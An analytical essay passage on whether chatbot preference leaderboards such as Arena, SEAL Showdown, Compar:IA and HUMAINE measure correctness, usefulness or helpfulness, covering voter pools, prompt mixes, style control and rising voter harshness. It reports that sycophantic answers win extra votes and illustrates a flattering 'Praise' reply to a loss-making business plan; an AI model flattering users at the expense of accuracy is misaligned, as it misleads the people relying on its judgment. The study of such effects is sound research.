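Inferring usefulness for long work from votes also requires assuming that a lead in short exchanges carries over to longer tasks. Arena's early votes mostly followed very short exchanges, while writing a thesis or repairing a large program takes hundreds of steps. Suppose model A gets 99% of steps right and model B gets 95%, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job. Over 20 steps, A succeeds 82% of the time and B 36%. In a battle over one step, even if voters spotted every error and split evenly otherwise, A would get only 52% of the votes, a lead of 14 Arena points. This example exaggerates the difference because real work allows for corrections,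 but a small lead in votes can still accompany a very large difference on long tasks, or no difference if the lead comes from style.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance in sustained, consequential tasks. They may be right, but the evidence they cite is about whether the comparison was fair. Some companies privately tested many variants and published the best, and Arena showed closed models more often than open ones. Finding out whether persuasive answers beat useful ones in votes would require observing people as they use the answers.

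### Helpfulness: what people want now and what is good for them

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. They defined a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, does so efficiently, asks for details it lacks, and redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest another approach to someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language. They treated honesty and harmlessness as separate requirements and accepted that the three can conflict.

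Anthropic and OpenAI's current guidelines count a person's longer-term interests as part of helpfulness. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to attend to the immediate request, the goal behind it, the unstated standards an answer should meet, the person's right to decide for themselves, and their wellbeing. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. In the 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to help users instead of flattering them, and to act as a "firm sounding board" when someone asks for criticism of their work.

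Neither company defines helpfulness as whatever the user approves of. To infer it from votes, we must assume that people vote for what they would still want after thinking it over, and that their choice harms no one else. The second assumption can easily fail. For example, someone who asks for a convincing fake review of a rival's restaurant will vote for the model that writes one, and the vote won't reflect the harm to the restaurant's owner.

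Philosophers have argued for decades over whether satisfying a person's preferences is the same as benefiting them. Bernard Williams described someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol that they believe is gin. Satisfying their preference for that drink would do them no good. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen, among others, pointed out that people with few options learn to want little, so their satisfied preferences may show only how far they have adjusted. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, wishing them well, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers from an illness years later, your wish has come true, but your life is no better.

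Many defenders of the preference view reply that only informed preferences count, meaning those a person would have with the relevant facts and time to think. This answers Williams's example, but it makes votes harder to read as helpfulness, because we don't know whether the voter knew the relevant facts. I find the view of the philosophers of economics Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson more useful. They hold that preferences are evidence of welfare but do not constitute it, and that the evidence is good when people are choosing for themselves, know what they are choosing and judge well. Someone could check these conditions for a given kind of prompt.

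*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), argues against using preferences as the target of alignment. The paper argues that preferences leave out the content of our values. When we call advice honest or cruel, we give a reason for or against it, but a ranking records only the order. The paper adds that people hold values that can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes that an assistant should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, much as we judge a teacher by more than popularity with pupils. Agreeing on such standards is slow political work and won't produce a weekly ranking of models. But the proposal explains why a sincere, well-informed vote can still miss something that makes an assistant good.

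### One prompt, four winners

A user pastes in a plan for a lunch delivery business and asks, "What do you think?" Each box sells for $12. The ingredients cost $7, the courier $4, and packaging and card fees $2, so every box loses $1. The plan forecasts a profit once sales grow from 50 boxes a day to 500. The user hopes to start soon with $40,000 an aunt has offered to lend. Here are four possible answers.

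| Answer | Contents | Wins on |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Calls the idea strong, agrees that growth will bring a profit, and sets out a launch campaign under neat headings | Expected satisfaction |
| Arithmetic | Points out the $1 loss, which becomes $500 a day at 500 boxes, and stops there; everything in it is true | Correctness |
| Repair | Points out the loss, shows that a minimum of two boxes per address would turn it into a $1 profit, and proposes a two-week trial; misstates the cost of a food permit | Task usefulness |
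| Disclosure | Makes the same points as Repair in less detail, and adds that the aunt should see the corrected figures before she lends | Helpfulness in the alignment sense |

The first verdict assumes a hopeful user who enjoys encouragement. A user who wanted to find flaws in the plan might be happiest with Arithmetic. Repair is more useful than Arithmetic even though it gets the fee wrong, because it leaves the user with a business that could work, and the permit office will correct the fee. Repair is also more useful than Disclosure if the user wants to open soon, since the aunt may withdraw when she sees the figures. If the aunt's interests count too, Disclosure beats Repair.

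A user's vote depends on which two answers appear. If Praise is paired with another flattering answer, nothing prompts the user to add up the costs, and the vote goes to the more pleasant one. If Praise is paired with Arithmetic, the user learns about the loss before voting and can check it with one sum. Many people would then vote for Arithmetic, while others would resent it. Voters in a battle therefore get help that they don't get in ordinary use, where only one answer appears. This makes it somewhat safer to infer correctness from a vote than if users judged each answer alone, at least when one answer includes a correction that the other lacks and the user can follow it.

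### The case for preference as the final standard

For many requests, the objections to votes seem irrelevant. Someone who asks for a limerick about their cat, a name for a boat or a picture of a castle in the rain wants something they will like. If they like A's limerick better, no hidden fact could prove them wrong. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, calls users' preference "the ultimate measure" of such a model and treats arena rankings as the de facto "gold standard". LMArena took a similar position on chatbots, describing preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and saying that a model just has to be better "in the eyes of the community".

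Defenders of user votes can also argue that the person who typed the prompt knows what they meant, what they already knew, and what they were going to do with the answer, while an expert who grades the reply later has to guess.

Experts are not obviously a better standard than voters. Cronbach and Meehl discussed checking a test for compulsive rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings, which had no special claim to be the standard because the psychiatrists were also working from a limited sample of behaviour. A panel of critics who score limericks is in the same position, so replacing the voters with the panel swaps one group's taste for another's. Jacobs and Wallach make a related point about fairness, which people disagree about because they hold different values. These disagreements often appear as technical disputes about measurement, and Jacobs and Wallach want them argued openly as disagreements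 about values. People probably disagree about "good writing" for the same reason.

There is also a political argument for counting votes, which at least leaves the decision with users. Anyone who overrules people's choices in the name of their real interests needs the authority to define those interests, and an AI company has interests of its own.

I think a user's vote needs no further validation as a verdict for that user when three things are true: the user can see everything that matters about the answer, the consequences affect only that user, and the user's own taste is the standard. The limerick, the boat and the castle meet all three conditions. An average over users is different, because a model can win most votes while giving a large minority the limericks they like least.

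Even when a request is open-ended, the voter's preference may not determine which response is better. A wedding toast has to please the guests, whose reactions the voter can only imagine. The question "Which country is right?", which Jung and colleagues found among Arena's prompts, has no agreed answer, but a user's preference doesn't settle it either, so the win rate depends on the voters' politics. Feedback on a business plan is also open-ended, but it can contain a calculation that is wrong whichever response the voter prefers.

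The argument about experts shows that their ratings also need validating, but it doesn't validate the voters' ratings. Some prompts have a standard that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether the code runs. About 30% of the prompts in the Arena votes from April to July 2025 that Jung and colleagues analysed were about programming and software, where a program can fail even if the voter liked reading it. The political argument is about who should decide, and a user's right to choose Praise doesn't make the forecast true.

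## Whose prompts and judgments are averaged, and how verdicts drift

How much votes reflect correctness or usefulness depends on what people ask and who is judging. Arena has released several large logs of past votes, which are fairly clear about the prompts but less clear about the voters. The logs also show that voters became harder to please over time.

### What people ask on Arena

Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts from Arena's first nine months into 600 topics. The largest, word play, made up 1% of the prompts, and poetry, recipes, pet care, sports and medical questions each made up less. They took this as a sign of diversity, but several small topics can together make up a large share. Jung and colleagues grouped the prompts in a 2025 release of about 136,000 votes under broader headings and found that 30% were about programming and software.

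Other figures for coding's share over the same period are lower. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the company's account of the 2025 release, puts the share at 26%, counting every conversation that involves code. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, assigned each English conversation one main topic and got 13%. All three figures can be right because they measure different things. Shares from two platforms are comparable only if they come from the same method of sorting prompts.

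English made up 77% of conversations up to January 2024 and slightly more than half in 2025. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, in which about 11% of prompts were in Chinese and 9% in Russian. In 86% of those battles, the voter chose after a single prompt. LMArena's figures for 2025 imply that about 82% of battles had a single prompt.

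Some prompts are tests rather than requests. About 9% of the 1.26 million votes were on prompts flagged in the log as recurring very often. In the 2025 release, Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" and more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, although the two replies often barely differed. Jung and colleagues considered these choices arbitrary. Some may reflect a real preference for the warmer reply, but either way they have little to do with what a model can do.

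### Arena compared with ordinary use

Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations describes what people ask an assistant in ordinary use. Caoui sorted the English prompts in two Arena releases into that study's categories.

| Main topic | Arena, June–August 2024 | Arena, April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
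| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The three largest categories on Arena also account for most of what people do with ChatGPT. The clearest difference is in technical prompts: coding and maths together made up 25% of Arena's prompts in 2024 and 17% in 2025, while on ChatGPT they fell from 12% to 5%. Arena's share was about twice ChatGPT's in the first period and more than three times in the second. These ratios are rough because different AI classifiers labelled the two sets of prompts. ChatGPT is also only one way of using AI, and its figures leave out work done in dedicated coding tools.

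Arena's mix also changes quickly. Between the two releases, writing's share of prompts fell 9 points and practical guidance's rose 9. That shift alone would have lowered the win rate of a model that is strong at writing. Some recorded shifts are artefacts, though. LMArena traced most of a drop in "instruction following" prompts to its switch to a stricter classifier.

The surplus of technical prompts probably helps some models. In Caoui's analysis, models with high scores on coding tests won more often on coding and maths prompts, but tended to do worse on writing, casual conversation and information seeking. Caoui considers the mix of prompts a smaller problem than voters whose tastes differ from other people's, because anyone with the logs can reweight the votes to match ChatGPT's topics, but reweighting can't correct for those differences in taste.

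### How rankings change with the topic

Jung and colleagues ranked the models in the 2025 release separately for each of about 50 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The overall ranking closely matched the rankings for applied engineering, home maintenance and servers, with correlations over 0.93. The correlation was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for processing and analysing data.

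None of the eight Anthropic Claude models in the release ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five on data-processing prompts. Minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, ranked 16 places lower on prompts about political and historical disputes than it did overall. It also took sides more often than any other model, though the sample was small.

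With so many models and topics, some large jumps will occur by chance. The maths result is too lopsided to be chance, since minimax-m1's win rate in maths was more than eight standard errors from its win rate elsewhere. But Jung and colleagues ranked models by win rate rather than Arena score, so a model could also have risen on one topic because it happened to meet weaker opponents there.

Scores also depend on when in a conversation people vote. Since 2025, visitors have been able to continue after voting, and Arena then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes in the 2025 release were the first in their session. When LMArena added the later votes, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The Gemini models did better when continuing from another Gemini model's answer, so part of the change may reflect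 how well a model continues a conversation that a different model began.

Arena acknowledges that the best model depends on the prompt. It publishes rankings by category, and in February 2026 it introduced Max, a product that sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best.

### Expert prompts

In November 2025 Arena added Arena Expert, a category that keeps only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, compares 139 models' scores on these prompts with their general scores, with style control on.

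On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440. By the conversion formula, Opus would win 49% of their general battles and 65% of their expert ones, so the general board would have been almost no help to someone choosing between them for specialist work.

"Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9. On average, Google's thinking models gained 16 points and its other models lost 29. Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining 85 points without extended thinking and about 52 with it.

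This comparison can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of better-informed judges, because on Arena the person who writes the prompt also casts the vote. Selecting prompts therefore also selects voters. Experts might notice errors that others miss, or hard prompts might produce answers that differ more in quality. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and to other voters.

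Chiang and colleagues ran a similar test with prompts of all kinds. They had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't see the models' names and spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases. Two students agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

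Voters and students preferred the same model overall, but the students preferred it by a wider margin. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of the battles according to the voters, and in 83% and 89% according to the two students. On the Arena scale, these are gaps of about 200, 270 and 370 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters overlooking factual errors. With only 160 battles per pair, the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that Arena's voters can rank two models correctly and still understate the gap between them.

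### A leaderboard with differently recruited voters

In September 2025 the data-labelling company Scale AI launched a rival leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that registered users chat with any model they choose in Scale's application, which occasionally offers them a comparison. They can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they were already using and one from another model, with the models' names hidden, and choose the left, the right, "both good" or "both bad". Arena's mid-chat battles, added in 2026, are similar.

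Scale knows much more about its voters than Arena knows about its own. It verifies them and allows each person one account. About 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, 89% have a college degree and 57% have an advanced or professional one, so they aren't a representative sample of the general public either. The voters are unpaid, but a Scale product manager told Bloomberg that they see free access to expensive models as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

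Coding makes up 12% of Showdown's prompts and reasoning tasks 4%. Most of the rest are questions, requests for text and small talk, and the majority require only a school or undergraduate education. Showdown's first ranking covered 13 entries. Showdown calculates ranks the way Arena calculates a model's best rank, so several models can share a place. Its style control covers length, formatting and loading time.

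| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

Claude models did well on Showdown, but none reached the overall top 20 in Arena's votes from the same summer. This doesn't establish that Showdown's users have different tastes, because Showdown ranked far fewer models, two of its top three were newer than the Arena votes, and much of the Claude models' good showing appears only with style control. Nobody has run the same models through both platforms with the same adjustments, so the effect of Showdown's recruitment is unknown.

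The two platforms do agree about thinking models. On Showdown, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1,075 without extended thinking and 1,033 with it. The thinking versions of the Claude models won more often on difficult prompts, but there were too few such prompts to lift their overall scores. Style control widened the gap because it removes the credit voters seem to give slow answers, and the thinking versions are slower. A company whose users ask hard questions would be wrong to conclude from the overall ranking that thinking doesn't help.

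### Who votes on Arena

Arena's logs don't record voters' ages, jobs or countries. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, and Bloomberg contrasts Scale's users with the tech enthusiasts that other platforms attract. Both descriptions are plausible, given how many prompts are about code, but neither is based on a survey of Arena's voters.

Arena's logs can be used to measure how unevenly people vote. Each vote up to August 2024 carries a scrambled identifier that Arena derived from the voter's network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts about 492,000 identifiers and 1.8 million votes, an average of 3.7 votes per identifier. But the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes that the study analysed. Showdown depends less on its heaviest users, since people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of its votes.

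If people's tastes were alike, it wouldn't matter much who votes most. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied how alike people's tastes are. They used a public set of Arena votes from 2023 and selected the 115 of 13,383 people who had voted in at least 25 battles. For each person, they ranked up to 20 models using only that person's votes, then measured the rank correlation between that ranking and the one from everyone's votes.

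Gârbacea and colleagues used two scoring methods to compare each person's ranking of models with the overall ranking. Elo ratings start every model at the same score and adjust the scores of the two competing models after each battle. With Elo, the average correlation was 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each person's votes, the average was 0.04, and 66 of the 115 people had correlations below 0.1. The researchers conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences and that a single leaderboard misleads them.

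The data are too thin to support this conclusion. These people entered 59 prompts each on average, which gives each of 20 models about six battles. Suppose that everyone had identical tastes and that the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six battles, a model's observed win rate has a random error of about 20 points, and the expected correlation between one person's win rates and the true ones is

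15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For someone with the minimum of 25 votes, the error is about 32 points and the correlation is 0.43, the same as the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found. If the spread is 15 points, as assumed here, chance alone could produce rankings as different as these.

The result near zero is also doubtful. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry fit captures individual taste better, and that Elo smooths each person's ranking toward the general one. But a personal Elo rating uses only that person's votes and starts all models level, so its correlation of 0.43 must come from agreement between the person and the crowd. A Bradley-Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. It gives a model that has won all three of its battles an infinitely high score, or whatever large number the software stops at, which probably scrambles many of the personal rankings.

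Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a program to predict a person's model scores from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average scores for everyone, the program's error was 35% lower for Elo scores and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores. However, they tested it on only 18 people and chose its settings using the same 18, which makes the result look better than it is.

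People surely differ, if only because they ask about different things. But this evidence doesn't show by how much, so it doesn't settle whether real preferences cluster tightly enough for a single ranking to fail a sizable group, as in the simulation by Haghtalab and colleagues. A better test would be to split each heavy voter's record in half at random and see whether the halves resemble each other more than they resemble the crowd's votes.

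### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

People often complain that an AI model has become worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies change models without renaming them. But people's expectations may also rise, and then the same answer disappoints them more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, from November 2026, uses Arena's votes to distinguish between these explanations.

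The researchers started with 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between two "frozen" models, which are either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models whose files anyone can download. They excluded 23 model names that might have referred to different models over time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

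They then looked at how often people voted "both are bad". A simple model shows why this vote is informative. A voter with a minimum standard r sees answers of quality q_a and q_b, rejects both if the better one is below r, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10, a voter with a standard of 5 picks the first and a voter with a standard of 7 rejects both, although they agree about which is better.

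To measure the change, the researchers fitted an equation to all the votes:

share of "both are bad" = α_p + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models p has its own starting level, α_p, which accounts for how good the two models are. So β is the average monthly change in verdicts on the same two models, and the arrival of stronger or weaker models can't affect it.

The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1% and rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. A check without any equation gave a similar result. Fourteen model pairs drew at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For every pair, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period. Overall the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with about five months between the average early and late vote.

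In 2024, voters chose "both are bad" more often but did not become worse at telling the models apart. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total, and the share of votes for one of the answers fell by about as much. Among the votes that did pick an answer, the stronger model won about two thirds throughout, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It dropped by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and levelled off only in December.

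The researchers then tested other explanations. People might have started asking harder questions, companies might have changed how they ran the same models, or the 56 changes to Arena's page might have affected the votes. The researchers repeated the estimate on subsets of the votes where each of these causes should be weak or absent.

| Votes used | Change in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
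| All frozen pairs | +1.71 |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts | +1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | +1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between any two page changes | +1.03 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | +2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

Most estimates in the first half of the table are below 1.71, so these causes may explain some of the rise, but a sizable part remains in each case.

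The last three rows concern the voters themselves. The researchers followed 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month and compared each one's later votes with its earlier ones. These voters became harsher at about the same rate as the crowd, which suggests that the crowd did not become harsher simply because sceptics replaced early enthusiasts. The strictest comparison, of the same voter on the same pair, uses only 11,642 votes, so its estimate is uncertain by more than a point either way. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

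Voters did not judge more harshly after a battle with a strong model. This fits better with voters' standards rising gradually with experience than with them jumping after a single impressive answer.

### Correcting for the drift

The drift was much the same for all models, so the researchers could remove most of it. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they set aside all its battles and used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become by each month. They then subtracted this estimate from the verdicts on that model.

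Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, by 1.40 points a month on average. A company that watched only its own model's figures would have concluded that the model was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and three models still had a significant upward trend.

The study's data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or more slowly since. A household or an office can share a network address, so the "same voter" might be someone who joined later and judges more harshly. The log contains no prompt text, so prompts could have become harder in ways that its difficulty labels miss. The log also doesn't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws. That difference matters for anyone who reads votes as evidence of correctness, because only voters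 who spot more flaws are better judges.

### Why the ranking can stay still while satisfaction changes

Arena scores depend only on comparisons between models. In its 2025 analysis of scores over time, LMArena fixed the scale by holding one old open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. If voters become more or less pleased with every model to the same degree, the order of the models does not change.

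The gaps can shrink, though. Suppose 70% of votes pick an answer, 20% are ties and 10% are "both are bad", and the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the votes that pick an answer. The study's own ratings split any vote without a winner evenly between the two models. By that rule, the stronger model's win rate is 62%, a lead of about 83 rating points. If the share of "both are bad" votes then rises by 14 percentage points and the share that picks an answer falls by the same amount, its win rate drops to 59% and its lead to about 66 rating points. The lead shrinks by a fifth, although the stronger model still wins two thirds of the votes that pick an answer.

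User satisfaction can also stay flat while the models improve. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model there in May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

That balance may not have lasted. In the two releases that Caoui compared, "both are bad" fell from 18.8% of English battles in mid-2024 to 11.4% in April–July 2025. Models may have improved faster than people's standards rose. But Arena also redesigned its site in May 2025, which may have changed who voted and how. Without unchanged models in the comparison, we can't attribute the fall to either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* recommends that platforms keep some frozen models in circulation for comparison, and that they ask voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

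## What moves a vote: regressions and controlled experiments

A vote depends on the two answers as well as on the person reading them. Researchers use two methods to study which features of an answer win votes. Some run regressions on logs of past votes to see which features the winning answers tend to have. Others run experiments in which they change a feature and watch what people choose. Arena's text ranking already depends on a regression, called style control.

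### Style control step by step

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* in August 2024. It wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

The method counts four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its headers, its bold passages and its list items. For each count n, it takes the difference between the two answers relative to their sum:

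(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales each difference so that one unit is a standard deviation, and adds the four results, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β_i − β_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The fit estimates the models' scores and the four γ values together. LMSYS also ran it with some of the terms left out.

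| Terms in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

By these figures, when two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer wins 56% of the votes, equivalent to a 43-point Arena advantage. A standard deviation more bold text raises the win rate only to 50.5%. Lists appear much more important when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

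The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking a good deal below first place. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

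### An answer nobody read

Suppose model A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than B's, and A wins 55% of their battles, a lead of 35 rating points. Style control predicts that A would win only 48.8% if the answers were equally long, which puts B 8 points ahead. But no voter compared equally long answers from A and B. The prediction comes from the pattern across all battles and doesn't specify what the equally long answers would contain. The formula gives 48.8% whether someone shortens A's answers or lengthens B's. Readers would lose nothing if the padding were cut from A's answers, but cutting a worked explanation might lose votes for a good reason.

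LMSYS called its own analysis observational and warned that length may go together with quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features it controlled for, using a Google model to rate answers' tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. But one of the post's examples of a very negative answer is a reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The answer correctly says this never happened and calls the question nonsense. If blunt corrections count as negative tone, adjusting for tone also changes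 how much credit models get for correcting users.

Which features a ranking adjusts for can matter as much as whether it adjusts at all. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They dropped ties and fitted three versions of the ranking: one unadjusted, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting plus length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

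When Zilinskas and colleagues tested bold text alone, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the regression included the other formatting features and to 11% in the full regression. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in any 50-word stretch, was associated with 17% higher odds, and length with 8%. These figures can't be compared directly with Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference between two answers, while LMSYS standardised the relative difference.

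The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's public board in July 2026, switching on its own control for length and formatting took OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because of their prior expectations, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, so they looked for outside evidence in seven capability benchmarks, which are tests with checked answers. The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with each of the seven than the unadjusted one, though every difference was within the margin of error and GPT-5.3 was missing from the main comparison. They recommend publishing both rankings and call for the randomised experiment that LMSYS had planned two years earlier.

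### HUMAINE: voting after a conversation

*The State of HUMAINE* is another large study of what moves votes outside Arena. It comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and sells AI developers access to human raters, so its conclusions bear on Prolific's own business. The study covers 51 models, 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and US, and 50,769 decisive votes, with data up to June 2026. Each person talked with two anonymous models about whatever they liked, then compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and named an overall winner.

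Prolific tried to predict the winner from measures of the conversations, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, together with quality scores from language models. It reached about 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed accuracy by about a point. Prolific also had a model study people's choices and propose features that might explain them. Scoring those features without knowing who had won made predictions 1.4 points worse, so the model's plausible explanations had been rationalisations.

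Part of the remaining 34% may come from differences between people that can't be predicted from the conversation. On another platform, Search Arena, three experts judged 100 battles between AI models that search the web and agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Prolific hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same conversations twice, which would show how much of the 34% comes from people judging inconsistently.

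A factor analysis of the ratings found that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance in the five answers each person gave, which means people mostly form one overall impression and rate everything to match. This figure is probably close to the 66% prediction accuracy by coincidence, because the two measure different things. Random guessing explains 0% of the variance but gets 50% of the votes right. Prolific's suggestion that the 65% sets the limit on prediction and explains the 66% therefore doesn't hold up.

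In about 42% of votes, the winner was rated better on every dimension, or on all but one, where it tied. In another 41%, it was rated better on one or a few dimensions and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, people chose a model that they had rated worse on at least one dimension. People were a little less keen to use the winner again in these votes than in the first group (4.27 out of 5, against 4.52), but a win rate counts both kinds of win equally.

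Prolific then measured how much each feature helps win votes. It first analyzed all the votes together, then added a score for each model to separate the effect of the conversation's features from the effect of model strength.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio with model strength held fixed | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
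| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Sycophancy here means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Its effect is less than half as large as that of substance, but Prolific found that it hardly changed when the fit also accounted for substance. Answers with well-calibrated confidence lost slightly more often than they won, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

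The pooled figure for sycophancy is 1.33, compared with 1.12 when model strength is taken into account. This gap implies that models that flattered more also tended to win more, though perhaps for other reasons. Prolific instead says the pooled figure is too high because weak models flatter more, but that would make flattery look less successful than it is and push the pooled figure below 1.12.

The result for length conflicts with Arena's, where longer answers clearly win. Extra length may matter less once answers are long, and recent models tend to write at length. In the French data, a standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. The results may also differ because people in HUMAINE had to read whole conversations. On Compar:IA, bold text had a smaller advantage in longer conversations (7%) than in single exchanges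 (30%), though people choose which conversations to continue, so the difference may have other causes.

Language models scored the content in these comparisons. This matters most for "substance", which depends on a model's judgment of whether the user got what they wanted. Prolific reports that thinking models received top scores for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half by people's preferences. Voters may undervalue careful answers or the scoring models may overvalue them, and outsiders can't check which because Prolific doesn't release the conversations.

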